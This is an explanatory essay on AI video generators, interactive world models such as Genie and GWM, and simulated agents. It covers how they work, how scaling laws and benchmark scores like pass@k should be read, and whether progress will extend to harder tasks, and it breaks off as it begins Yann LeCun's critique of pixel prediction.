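# Will progress in AI video generation and simulated robotic agents continue to harder tasks?

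## What is being forecast: video generators, simulated agents and harder tasks

A video generator is a neural network that produces video from text, images or earlier frames. A simulated agent is a program that observes a virtual world, such as a video game or a physics engine, and chooses actions in it to reach a goal. Some simulated agents play games, while others stand in for physical robots, which learn slowly and break things as they learn. The two lines of research now overlap because an agent can practise inside a video generator that responds to its actions. Forecasters often cite both as early signs of what AI will do more generally. How far that is justified depends partly on how the systems work and partly on what people mean by a harder task.

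### How a video generator works

Most current video generators share a basic design. *FrameForge* (2026), a paper on image generation, describes the typical model as a compressor joined to a "diffusion transformer". *Moving Alphabet* (2026), a study of training data, uses the same parts so that its findings apply to deployed systems. Alibaba's open model Wan is a useful example because its technical report, *Wan* (2025), gives the sizes.

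Wan first compresses a video clip with an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn together. The encoder turns the clip into a much smaller code, and the decoder rebuilds the clip from that code. A clip of 81 frames at 1280 by 720 pixels, about five seconds long, contains some 224 million colour values. Its code has roughly a quarter as many moments in time and an eighth as many points along each side of the picture, with 16 numbers at each point. That makes about 4.8 million numbers, some 46 times fewer. The *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2025) describes a model that compresses the picture more, by 16 times along each side. All the later work happens on the code, and the decoder turns the result back into pixels at the end. The common phrase "predicting pixels" is therefore slightly loose, because these models predict a compressed code whose purpose is to reproduce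 the pixels.

The main network then learns to remove noise. Wan's developers take the code of a real clip, $x_1$, and a block of random noise of the same size, $x_0$, and blend the two:

$$x_t = t\,x_1 + (1-t)\,x_0$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the clean clip). The network $u$ receives the blend, the value of $t$ and the clip's caption $c$, and must predict the direction that leads from the noise to the clip, which is $x_1 - x_0$. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the squared error small:

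$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert u(x_t, c, t; \theta) - (x_1 - x_0)\rVert^2$$

This version of diffusion is called flow matching. To make a new clip, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict a direction, moves a little way along it, and repeats, typically about 50 times for Wan. A single large step would produce a blur, because the starting noise carries no information about any particular clip, so the prediction with the smallest expected error points towards the average of all clips that fit the caption. A small step gives faint structure, so the next prediction can be more specific, and the picture gradually sharpens. Different starting noise leads to a different clip, so the same prompt can give a good result on one attempt and a bad one on the next.

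The network that does the predicting is a transformer, the same kind of network that underlies language models. It cuts its input into small pieces called tokens, and a mechanism called attention lets each token use information from every other. Wan cuts its code into patches of two points by two, which gives 75,600 tokens for the five-second clip. Attention runs across both the picture and time, which is how the ball in frame 60 matches the ball in frame 10. The compute it needs grows with the square of the number of tokens, so doubling the length of a clip quadruples it. *Wan* reports that attention takes up to 95% of training time at a million tokens. At this resolution, a million tokens is about 70 seconds of video. Clips from Tencent's model run for 5 to 10 seconds.

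A separate language network turns the prompt into a list of vectors. In Wan, every layer of the transformer attends to those vectors as well as to the video. The model in *Moving Alphabet* puts words and video patches into one sequence and applies attention to the whole sequence. Google's *Veo*, the report on the Veo 3 generator, describes the same process running jointly on a code for video and a code for sound.

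To train its video generator, Tencent's team started with more than 10 million hours of raw video, cut it into clips of 2 to 10 seconds, and kept about 800 million clips after filtering out those that were static, unattractive or poorly made. Descriptions of web videos usually lack detail, so developers also train separate models to write fuller captions.

Video generators are trained to remove noise from footage, and the training loss doesn't mention gravity, solidity or cause. If a model has learned that a ball still exists when it rolls behind a box, it learned this because it helped remove noise from footage of balls and boxes. Disagreements about the future of these systems are largely about how much they can learn from this kind of training.

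### From clip to learned simulator

Wan generates all the frames of a clip together, and its attention runs both ways through time, so later frames affect earlier ones. This suits a film but cannot work in a game, where later frames depend on keys the player has not yet pressed.

An interactive model has to produce frames in order, a few at a time, and take account of each action as it arrives. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness*, a survey of the field, write this as

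$$x_{t+1:t+\Delta} \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x_{\le t},\ \alpha_{<t+\Delta},\ c)$$

The model draws the next $\Delta$ frames from a probability distribution that depends on the frames so far ($x_{\le t}$), past and proposed actions ($\alpha$), and other conditions such as a text description ($c$). A world model predicts how a scene will change, usually in response to actions. A learned simulator is a world model that has learned from video and that a person or an agent can act in step by step. The actions may be key presses, camera movements or robot commands.

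Step-by-step control is older than today's video generators. *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling* (2026), another survey, traces it back to systems such as Dreamer and MuZero, whose recurrent networks did not scale well. Developers can now convert a finished video generator instead. *Astra* (2025), a paper on interactive world models, adds a small network that translates actions into the same kind of features as the video code, and makes the pretrained generator predict the next stretch of video from the past video and the current action. Runway's *Introducing GWM-1* (2025) presents a similar commercial model, which is built on the company's Gen-4.5 video generator and works frame by frame in real time, controlled by camera movements, robot commands or speech.

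To run at 24 frames per second, a model must generate each frame in about 42 milliseconds. That is too short for 50 rounds of noise removal, so developers train versions that need only a few. *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026) summarizes the results: GameNGen ran the shooting game Doom at 20 frames per second on a single chip, and Google DeepMind's Genie 3, since followed by Genie 4, reached 24 frames per second at 720p.

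Memory is harder. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced Genie 3, it explained that each frame must agree with a history that keeps growing, so if a user walks back to a place after a minute, the model has to find the relevant frames from a minute ago and match them. The model also generated that history itself, so a small mistake in one frame becomes part of the input for the next. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* acknowledges that inaccuracies tend to increase the longer a world runs.

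A simulator with hand-written rules does not have this problem. The door behind the player stays where it was because a variable in memory records its position. But somebody must write every rule and model every object. Some systems now combine the two approaches. In *Matrix-Game 4.0*, an ordinary game engine keeps track of a low-detail version of the scene, and the video model adds materials, vegetation and smoke.

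A long, attractive video also doesn't show that a model can serve as a simulator. Fan and colleagues insist on testing directly whether the model responds to controls and whether the consequences of actions persist. If a player turns left, the view should turn left, and a window the player broke should still be broken when the player returns.

### How agents learn to act

Almost all agents work in the same loop. The agent receives an observation, and its policy, a rule that is usually a neural network, turns the goal and the history of observations into an action. The world then changes, and the agent receives another observation and, in some settings, a reward, which is a number that scores what happened. For example, Google DeepMind's game-playing agent in *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) sees the screen, receives an instruction in words, and acts through a keyboard and mouse, as a human player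 would. It has no access to the game's internal records.

One of the two main ways to train a policy is imitation. Developers record what people see on the screen and what they do as they carry out tasks, and the policy learns to give high probability to the person's action in each situation. This is ordinary supervised learning, which is stable and fairly cheap once the recordings exist. But the recordings cover only the situations that people got into. An agent that makes a mistake may end up in a situation no competent player reached, where it has no example to follow and makes another mistake.

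The other is reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries things and training makes the actions that led to higher total reward more likely. The agent can discover methods that no demonstrator showed and learn from the mistakes it makes during training. It needs a great many trials, and most of them fail at first, which is the main reason to train it in a simulator. It also needs a reward. The rules of chess supply one, but a commercial adventure game has nothing that signals "the player has now built a decent shelter", so someone must write a check. SIMA 2's developers paired each starting point and instruction with a function that verifies success. For commercial games, these automatic tests often work by reading the text on the screen.

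Large projects now tend to use both methods in sequence. SIMA 2 started as a Gemini model already trained on general data, then learned to imitate human play, and was then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks where success could be checked.

### Four senses of "harder"

The simplest way for a task to be harder is to be longer. A minute of video is harder to generate than five seconds, and "build a shelter, then light a fire in it" is harder than either step alone. The SIMA Team's tests include sequences in which the agent gets each instruction after completing the previous one, and a sequence counts as a success only if the agent completes every instruction.

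A task can also be harder because it allows fewer acceptable outcomes. Far fewer clips would satisfy the prompt "The same dog as in this photograph, filmed from the left, picks up the red ball and drops it in the bucket" than "A dog on a beach", and a viewer can check each detail. For agents, the SIMA Team made some tests stricter while barely changing the length of the task, by capping the number of actions an agent may take after completing it. An agent that reaches the goal by chance and then moves on no longer passes.

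Tests differ in how unfamiliar they are to an agent, and reports are often vague about this. An agent may start from a saved position it never encountered in training, but in a game it trained on, with the same menus and objects. Or it may be tested in a held-out environment, which is kept entirely out of its training. Even then, the pretrained model it is built on may have learned a good deal about that environment. One of SIMA 2's held-out environments is Minecraft, and there is plenty of text and video about it online. Another is ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2's developers chose partly because it entered early access only in June 2024.

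The last sense of "harder" is reliability, where the task itself need not change. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems that a system solves at least once in k attempts. If a system succeeds on a fifth of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 89%. The chance that all ten succeed is about one in ten million. A film-maker who can pick the best of ten clips needs only one success, but a robot that carries a pan of hot oil across a kitchen ten times a day needs to succeed every time.

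Progress in one of these senses need not bring progress in the others. A developer can lengthen clips without making them follow instructions any better, and an agent can become reliable in familiar games while still failing in a new one. Scores also depend on how hard the test is. When the SIMA Team made its tests longer and stricter, the older SIMA 1 agent scored lower than before, although the agent had not changed.

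### What length does to the odds

Length and reliability connect through a piece of arithmetic that recurs in every argument about agents. Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, that each step succeeds with probability $p$, that the steps are independent, and that a single failure ruins the task. The chance of finishing is $p^n$. It falls to one half when

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

which is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate per step.

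| Success per step | Steps until the chance of finishing is 80% | Steps until it is 50% | Chance of finishing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 22 | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 223 | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 2,231 | 6,931 | 90% |

A system that gets 99% of steps right fails half of its 69-step tasks. The same table also gives grounds for optimism, because going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point on a test of single steps but multiplies the feasible length by ten. So a curve that looks flat on short tasks can hide fast growth on long ones. A time horizon is the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that a system completes at a stated success rate, and it depends on the rate chosen. In this model, requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts the length to about a third.

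The formula $p^n$ makes strong assumptions, including that errors are independent, and it can be wrong in either direction. For example, an agent might never err except when it meets one kind of menu that it cannot read. If that menu appears at the start of half of all tasks, the agent succeeds on 50% of short tasks and 50% of very long ones, which $p^n$ describes badly. Errors can also make further errors more likely, as they do for an imitator that has drifted away from its examples, and then the chance of finishing falls faster than the formula predicts.

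The ability to recover from errors has the largest effect on how long a task an agent can complete. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine errors in ten without losing much time, only one step in a thousand causes it to fail. The task length at which it succeeds half the time then rises from 69 steps to about 693, even though it makes errors just as often. The SIMA Team included examples of error correction in its training data. But some mistakes, such as dropping a pan on the floor, can't be repaired, and an agent must notice a mistake before it can fix it.

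Learned simulators are at a disadvantage in correcting errors. An agent that turns the wrong way in a hand-built world still sees accurately where it is, and can turn back. A video model that puts a door in the wrong place gets no outside correction, because its own last frames are the only record of the scene. Errors will tend to persist unless developers give the model another reference, such as the game engine in *Matrix-Game 4.0*.

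Any figure for success per step needs a definition of "step", because the word can mean a single key press or a whole errand such as "fetch the wood". An agent that completes 80% of such errands will finish a chain of ten about 11% of the time.

### Three forecasts that could turn out false

"Will progress continue?" is too loose to be wrong. It contains at least three separate forecasts.

One question is whether some system will reach a stated score on the present version of an existing test by a stated date. This is easy to settle, but it is also easy to read too much into the result, because developers can aim at a known test and its answers can leak into training data. The highest achievable score may also be below 100%. Experienced players missed some of SIMA 2's tasks because of the time limits, a few of which were as short as three seconds.

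Another forecast concerns new and harder tests, which do not exist when the forecast is made, so it needs more careful wording. The forecaster can specify beforehand that the test will be the next one of a given kind from an independent group, with tasks longer or less familiar than those of its predecessor, and then predict the best system's score at publication and a year later. If scores on old tests rise but scores on each new test start near zero and stay there, this forecast has failed even though the first came true.

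Another forecast is about breadth, meaning whether gains appear across many unlike tasks, including ones for which nobody collected training data. An average score doesn't show this, because a system that improves from 50% to 90% on half its tasks and stays at 50% on the rest has the same average, 70%, as one that improves from 50% to 70% on all of them. A forecast about breadth should state what share of task types must pass a threshold, and whether a single system must pass them all or a specialist for each is enough. Claims about rapid, general gains in intelligent behaviour require both this forecast and the second to come true.

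People who believe in scaling expect the answer to all three questions to be yes, because they think more data, more computing power and larger models will keep making these systems more capable. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) called continued scaling "a promising path" towards simulators of the physical world. Critics of pixel prediction think the method wastes effort on visual detail that nobody can predict and no agent needs, and that machines will have to predict something more abstract before they can understand a scene or plan in it. A more sceptical group expects the systems to improve slowly and unevenly, with many years between a striking demonstration and a machine that works every time.

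## The view that scaling will keep delivering

The case for scaling starts with the supply of training data. A network can learn to remove noise from almost any footage, and the internet holds an enormous amount of it. As developers use more computing power for training, the network's error falls predictably. The network also gains abilities that nobody set out to teach, as language models did. Agents can practise inside a video model that responds to their actions, so better video models should lead to better agents. If all this holds, progress depends only on more chips and more video, not on a new idea.

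OpenAI made an early version of this argument when it presented its video generator Sora in February 2024. Many of the argument's prominent advocates sell the models in question. In a January 2026 post, *Project Genie*, Google offered the worlds of Genie 3 to US subscribers of its AI Ultra plan. Runway sells video generation, and its co-chief executive, Anastasis Germanidis, gives one of the fullest statements of the case in *Runway*, an essay he wrote with the newsletter Not Boring while Runway was sponsoring the newsletter. These commercial interests do not make the claims false, but companies choose which clips to publish, so a result that outsiders could repeat deserves more weight than a demonstration reel.

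### The record since 2024

Early text-to-video models made silent clips of a few seconds. Developers have since competed on length, sound and control. Companies use "length" to mean several different things, so it is the hardest of these to interpret, even though it is the easiest to quote.

One meaning is the amount of video a model generates in a single pass. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) announced on 31 July that the Seedance 2.5 generator had gone from 15 seconds to 30, with sound. Doubling a clip's length more than doubles the computation needed for attention. A clip can also contain several connected shots. One of the company's examples follows a singer from her dressing room, down a corridor and onto the stage.

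Clip lengths in other products don't follow the same upward trend. Mediasat reported that Google released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash on 5 November 2026 with clips of up to 15 seconds, up from 10 seconds in the late August version. Yet R&D World's survey of the field after Genie 3 launched in 2025 put the limit for ordinary Sora users at roughly 20 seconds. Companies choose clip lengths partly to suit their customers, and Google presents 15 seconds as enough for a complete advertisement, so the longest clip on sale is a poor measure of what the technology can do.

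Users can also lengthen a video by asking the model to continue from an existing clip. Seedance 2.5 allows several rounds of this, and ByteDance Seed claims that the results can last several minutes and keep the same characters and settings. But small errors can carry over from one round to the next, so a face that has changed slightly may stay changed.

Interactive worlds have no fixed clip length, so the relevant measures are how long a session can run and how long the scene stays consistent. Reports about Google DeepMind's Genie models often confuse the two. The Decoder's *DeepMind's Genie 2 generates playable 3D worlds from single images* reported that users could explore a Genie 2 world for up to a minute. The Tech Portal's *Google newly released Genie 3 can create virtual environments from text prompts* (2025) gave a figure of only 10 to 20 seconds for the same model. Parker-Holder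 and Fruchter's *Genie 3* (2025) announced the next version and described worlds that stay largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory that reaches back about one minute.

Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026 as a preview for a small group of testers. According to The Indian Express, it can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3. This is double Genie 3's one-minute memory, but not the "several minutes" its developers also claimed. Google DeepMind gives Genie 4's limit as "a few minutes" of continuous interaction. On 18 November, Google opened Genie 4 to AI Ultra subscribers, with continuous use limited to about one minute for now, according to Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026). Google also raised Genie 3's limit from 60 seconds to three minutes, so subscribers can use the older model for longer sessions.

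Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (September 2026) describes an interactive world with no preset duration. But the model could still fail to reproduce the starting room accurately later in a session.

| System | Date | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora, consumer version | 2025 | Longest clip on offer | About 20 seconds |
| Seedance 2.5 | July 2026 | Single pass | 30 seconds |
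| Seedance 2.5 | July 2026 | Repeated extension | Several minutes |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | November 2026 | Longest clip on offer | 15 seconds |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | Visual memory | About 1 minute |
| Genie 3 | November 2026 | Session for subscribers | Up to 3 minutes |
| Genie 4 | October 2026 | Consistent scene, as reported | Up to 2 minutes |
| Genie 4 | November 2026 | Session for subscribers | About 1 minute |
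| GWM Worlds 2 | September 2026 | Session | No preset limit |

Progress in sound and control is easier to see. Veo 3 added built-in sound to Google's clips in 2025. By autumn 2026, GWM Worlds 2 and Genie 4 were both generating sound, including conversation, while the user moved around. Genie 3 could respond in real time at 720p, which Genie 2 had managed only in a version with worse pictures. Genie 3 can now also start from a real American location in Google Street View, according to *Like 2021 with LLMs*, heise online's interview with Google's Genie researchers. In Genie 4, a user can type an instruction mid-scene to change the weather, add a character or move the camera. Mynavi News notes that researchers had already shown such edits with Genie 3, but the first public version of Project Genie left them out.

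Runway's new model is useful evidence for the scaling view because the company built it from a general generator of video and sound, without needing a separate system to model space and objects. Runway first trained the generator further on descriptions that separate what persists in a world (its layout, its characters, laws such as gravity) from a timed list of events, each addressed to a character or to the scene. It then retrained the result to produce frames in order and in real time.

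Genie 4 is less clear evidence for scaling, because Google's Gemini models, which can reason in language, help to keep its scenes coherent. Gemini 3.8 Flash can also guide it by splitting a goal into steps, checking the generated frames to see whether each step succeeded, and revising the plan. Google DeepMind's announcement, as quoted in The Indian Express, describes such hybrids as a promising path. Advocates of scaling can fairly reply that Gemini is itself a product of scale, but the improvement from Genie 3 to Genie 4 doesn't show what more video alone would have achieved. The hybrid also still drifts, as Google DeepMind admits, and the drift is more noticeable after several complicated edits.

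### A general task and a great deal of video

Germanidis has argued that teaching models to predict pixels directly is the best route to general-purpose simulation. He starts with babies, who can't read but learn a great deal by watching. He describes language as a compressed summary. "The man walked down the street" leaves out the man's gait, the light, the traffic and nearly everything else a camera would record. A model that learns from video can find regularities that nobody has described, because it isn't limited to what people thought worth writing down.

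Another argument for scaling is that video is plentiful. Recordings of robots at work are scarce, because somebody has to own and operate the robot, whereas Germanidis calls video data practically infinite. Runway therefore trains one large model on video and adapts it to different uses with further training. Praxis-1, which the company presented on 30 September 2026, is a world action model, a policy for robots built on a video generator. Robotics developers are supposed to be able to adapt it to their own machines with much less robot data than they would otherwise need. This approach follows Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods that make use of more computing power have tended to beat methods into which experts build their knowledge by hand.

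Usable video is plentiful but not unlimited, which weakens the argument from supply somewhat. The clips that Tencent's team kept for its generator total between 0.4 and 2.2 million hours, so the team discarded at least three quarters of the raw footage. Babies are also an imperfect precedent because, as the essay describes, they watch, try the thing clumsily and watch again. Pretraining gives a video generator only the watching. It trains on footage of millions of people lifting cups, but not on the results of its own commands to a hand. Runway adds the trying afterwards, with data from each robot. How much of that data a robot needs is an empirical question that the abundance of video doesn't settle.

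### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its size, its data or the computing power spent on its training. The standard form is

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the error on clips held out from training, $C$ is the total computing power, and $A$, $E$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the measurements. The exponent $\alpha$ is negative, so error falls as computing power rises. $E$ is the error that would remain even with unlimited computing power, because some details, such as the movement of every leaf in the wind, can't be predicted. Each tenfold increase in $C$ shrinks the part of the error above $E$ by the same fraction.

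To fit such a curve, researchers train many fairly small models, varying their size and training time. For each amount of computing power, they record the lowest error any model reached, and they draw the curve through those points. If the curve continues smoothly, a developer can estimate a much larger model's error before paying to train it. These estimates are important to the scaling view because they predict how much better a larger model will be.

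*Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) found such laws for video by fitting validation loss, the error on held-back clips, to model size and training budget. It also fitted laws for the best learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the network's weights, and the best batch size, which is the amount of data in each step. The best values change as models grow. If a large model trains with settings that suit a small one, it performs worse than it should, and the fitted loss curve is wrong.

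*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) examines the effect of model size in more detail. The researchers trained video models with 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on driving footage, using about 10 million samples for each. The curve they fitted to the measured losses was off by only 0.56% on average. They extended it to a model with 9 billion parameters, about eight times larger than any they had trained, and concluded that substantial gains remained available.

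The same curve also shows that small gains require much larger models. It predicts that increasing a model's size 3.3 times, from 134.9 million to 447.3 million parameters, will reduce its loss from 0.0963 to 0.0880, or about 9%. At that rate, with the amount of training fixed, halving the loss would take a model roughly 10,000 times larger, or larger still if the curve is approaching a floor. Developers would also add data, which helps, but further gains could become unaffordable even if the trend remains predictable.

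The exponent may not stay constant either. *RoboJEPA* (2026) studies a world model for robots that predicts compressed features of a scene instead of pixels. It compares four shapes of curve by how well each predicts results left out of the fit. A "second-order" power law, in which the exponent itself can change, did best. On DROID, a collection of real robot recordings, its error was 0.0006, compared with 0.0020 for the standard power law. On the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa, the errors were 0.0014 and 0.0037. So extrapolation works in this case too, but with a different curve from the standard one. The result also weakens one argument for Runway's approach. If models that don't predict pixels improve just as predictably, then predictable improvement is a reason to scale but doesn't settle what the model should predict.

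A larger problem is that a lower loss doesn't show that a model has gained a new ability. The driving model's loss might fall from 0.0963 to 0.0880 because the model has learned that a van can hide a pedestrian, or because it renders asphalt better. The loss is an average over everything in the clip, and asphalt takes up more of the clip than pedestrians do. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* treats validation loss as an effective stand-in for performance, with support from earlier studies. That may be reasonable for general video quality, but none of these curves plots mazes solved or tasks completed, so the claim about new abilities needs separate evidence.

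### Abilities nobody trained for

The best-known evidence is a Google DeepMind paper, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025). It tested what Veo 3 could do zero-shot, meaning from an instruction alone, without training on that task. The researchers gave the model a picture as its first frame and a written instruction, and it generated eight seconds of video. To have it find the edges in a photograph, for example, they asked for a video in which black outlines appear and the objects fade away. To have it solve a maze, they asked for a red circle to slide along the white path to a green circle.

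The researchers generated 18,384 videos. They used 744 of these for a broad survey of 62 tasks, with 12 attempts at each, and judged the results themselves. Results varied widely. Veo 3 succeeded in all 12 attempts at sharpening a blurred photograph and in all 12 at producing a plausible video of robot hands opening a jar. It drove a pictured robot to a marked area in 7 attempts and popped numbered bubbles in the right order in only one. When the instruction was to get a walnut out of an aquarium, 11 videos showed a person using a tool, but the tool passed through the glass in 10 of them.

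Wiedemer and colleagues take any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, and a rate near one as a sign that it is reliable. This is a generous standard. One success in twelve does mean something when the task has many possible wrong answers, but it is far from a usable skill. They also report that Veo 3 couldn't find a five-letter word in a grid, point out the differences between two pictures or put a jigsaw piece in the right way round.

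The team used the other 17,640 videos to measure seven tasks more carefully. Most of the headline scores are pass@10, the result of the best of ten attempts.

| Task | Veo 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing edges in photographs (score from 0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.90 for the best specialist model |
| Outlining each object (overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.73 for Google's image editor Nano Banana; a specialist model, SAMv2, does better |
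| Lining up the right number of animals | Up to 93% | About 69% for guessing |
| Solving 5×5 mazes | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |
| Visual analogies with a reflection or rotation (one attempt) | Below 33% | 33% for guessing |

The remaining two tasks were image editing and completing a symmetrical pattern. When editing images, Veo 3 preserved detail well but tended to move the camera or animate people without being asked. It beat both Veo 2 and Nano Banana by a wide margin on the pattern task.

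The animal test shows how much allowing ten attempts can inflate a model's score. The pictures contained between one and nine animals, so a random guess is right one time in nine, and ten guesses include at least one right answer with probability $1-(8/9)^{10}$, or about 69%. Veo 3 scored 93%, which is better than guessing but much less impressive than it looks without that comparison.

The same arithmetic applies to the mazes. Suppose that every maze is equally hard and that each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$. Then

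$$1-(1-p)^{10} = 0.78 \quad\text{gives}\quad p = 1 - 0.22^{1/10} \approx 0.14$$

A model with a 14% chance of solving any maze on each attempt would therefore solve about 78% of them within ten attempts. Real mazes vary in difficulty, so Veo 3's average single-attempt rate is higher than 14%, because repeated successes on an easy maze add nothing to pass@10. At the other extreme, Veo 3 might solve 78% of the mazes every time and the rest never. Its average single-attempt rate is thus between 14% and 78%. Wiedemer and colleagues plot this rate on a graph but don't state it in their text. In a separate demonstration with a mouse and a piece of cheese, Veo 3 solved a different maze in 2 of 12 attempts.

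The improvement over Veo 2 remains when the scores are converted to single-attempt success rates. By the same reasoning, a pass@10 of 14% means that Veo 2 succeeded on between 1.5% and 14% of single attempts. The lowest rate consistent with Veo 3's result is therefore about as high as the highest rate consistent with Veo 2's. The team checked the paths automatically, frame by frame, and rejected any video in which the circle crossed a wall or the goal moved. This large improvement came within about half a year, and anyone with access to the public models could have repeated the test.

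It is harder to know which part of the system solved the tasks. Google's public interface passes each request through a language model that rewrites the prompt before the video model receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues treat the whole system as one unit and acknowledge that the language model probably solved some tasks, such as the small Sudoku. To check the most important cases, they gave the pictures to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts images, which couldn't reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry task or the robot navigation by itself. The rewriter is therefore unlikely to have supplied those answers, but they checked only a few of the tasks.

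Gemini did much better when the researchers drew the mazes in text characters, beating Veo 3 on the small mazes but falling behind on the 9×9 ones. Nano Banana matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but failed on every irregular one. The researchers conclude that it helps to solve a visual problem step by step in pictures. They call this a "chain of frames", after the chain of thought in which a language model writes out intermediate steps. The results on 9×9 and irregular mazes support this conclusion, although they cover only a few models and one kind of puzzle.

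The results depended heavily on how the prompt was worded. On the symmetry task, Wiedemer and colleagues tried ten prompts that asked for the same thing. With random patterns, the best prompt succeeded 68% of the time and the worst 4%. They infer that their scores are lower bounds, since a better prompt might always exist. That is true of what the model can do when prompted well, but scores from carefully chosen prompts overstate how well a robot or an editing program would perform with whatever wording occurs to its user.

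Apart from removing noise, none of the visual tasks was an explicit aim of Veo 3's training, but similar footage may well have been in the training data. Veo 3 outlined objects better against a green background than a white one (0.74 against 0.66), and the researchers suggest that the widespread use of green screens may be the reason. The web presumably contains plenty of animated mazes too. Learning from such examples without labels is still an achievement, and the scaling view predicts it. But it doesn't show that Veo 3 would do as well on a problem unlike anything on video.

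Finally, the study compares two products, Veo 2 and Veo 3, and Wiedemer and colleagues don't report how the two differ in size, data or computing power. The rise from 14% to 78% is good evidence that video models were improving quickly in 2025, but we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from scale and how much from better captions, better data or a better prompt rewriter.

### The analogy with language models

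Wiedemer and colleagues think machine vision may be at a point similar to where language models were when OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-3 did worse than specialist models on many tasks, and critics thought it too large to be practical, but it mattered because one model could attempt nearly any task from a prompt. Within a few years, general models had replaced most specialist ones. The researchers compare Veo 3 to a language model that has finished its first training but has not yet learned from instructions and human feedback. The headline of the interview in heise online likewise compares world models today to language models in 2021.

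The two kinds of model are alike in several ways. Both learn from a general task on web data, take on new tasks through prompts, and started out behind specialist models. If the analogy holds, an obvious next step for developers is to train video models further on tasks whose results a program can check, and mazes would suit this very well.

The analogy is weaker for the content of the data. People write to explain things, so text is full of reasons, corrections and intermediate steps. Video mostly shows what happened. A film of a chess game records the moves but not the options the players rejected. Germanidis would say that text leaves out most of the world, and he is right. The disagreement is about which omission does more harm, and the answer probably depends on the task. Tying a bow tie is easier to learn from film, for example, while tax law is easier to learn from text.

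Reasoning in video also takes a lot of computation. A language model can write an extra step of reasoning in a few dozen tokens, whereas five seconds of video in Alibaba's Wan takes 75,600 tokens. Veo 3 had to solve each problem within an eight-second video, and it often kept animating the scene after reaching the answer, which could spoil the final frame. The researchers therefore report separate scores for the last frame and the best frame, but outside a test nobody knows in advance which frame is best.

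More attempts don't help with every kind of error. Wiedemer and colleagues found that success within ten attempts (pass@10) was consistently higher than success in one (pass@1), with no sign of levelling off, and they expect methods that spend more computing power on each answer to raise performance. This is plausible for mazes, because a program can pick out the attempt that worked. But when they took the majority answer on analogies involving a reflection or rotation, the score fell as the number of attempts rose. Veo 3 tended to reflect or rotate the object along the wrong axis, and when a model makes the same mistake in most attempts, the majority answer is wrong.

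A more general reason for caution is that GPT-3 was chosen as a precedent because it turned out well. The analogy would be stronger evidence if people had used it to make predictions that could fail. Wiedemer and colleagues come close to making one when they write that video models will probably replace most specialist vision models once they are cheap and reliable enough. A fair test would be whether a later general video model, without training on either task, scores above the specialist's 0.90 on edge detection and outlines objects better than SAMv2, preferably on its first attempt.

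### Worlds for agents to practise in

The last step in the case is that video models can help train agents. People can build only so many practice worlds by hand, while a learned simulator can produce a new one from a sentence. Parker-Holder and Fruchter write of an "unlimited curriculum" of environments and regard world models as a key step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people across most intellectual work. A trainer can also use text instructions to start a storm or put an obstacle in the agent's way, creating situations that would be rare or dangerous in reality.

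If this works, advances in video models and agents could reinforce each other. Better video models would give agents more realistic practice, and more capable agents would be useful in more places, bringing in revenue to pay for still better video models. Training agents this way would also answer the objection that a video generator learns only from observation, because the agent inside it can act and see what follows.

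So far the published demonstrations are small. With Genie 2, DeepMind's researchers had their SIMA agent follow instructions such as "Open the blue door" in a generated room. With Genie 3, they gave a later version of the agent a set of goals in each world, and it pursued them by sending movement commands to Genie 3, which was not given the goals. This matters because a simulator given the goal might simply generate a scene in which the agent reached it.

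One of the robotics experiments with Genie 4 lacks that safeguard. Google DeepMind describes how Gemini 4 Argon, a language model, writes a detailed plan for a task and passes the steps as captions to Genie 4 while it generates the scene. In the published example, Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo plays draughts. Because the captions describe what is supposed to happen next, the video may show only what success would look like, so it is weak evidence that the plan would work on a real robot.

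TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* raises a related objection to Google's talk of AGI, which the article treats partly as marketing. Practice in a generated world is useful only if that world behaves enough like the real one, and an agent trained with the wrong physics may become very good at problems that exist only in the simulation. Generating unlimited worlds doesn't help if they all come from the same model and share its errors. If every world gets the physics of a full cup tipping over wrong in the same way, more practice will reinforce the agent's mistake.

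## The view that predicting pixels is the wrong method

Yann LeCun agrees with Runway and OpenAI that machines can learn a great deal about the physical world from video, but he disagrees about what they should learn to predict. LeCun won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) cites an interview in which he said trying to build "a generative model that predicts every detail of the future" will fail.

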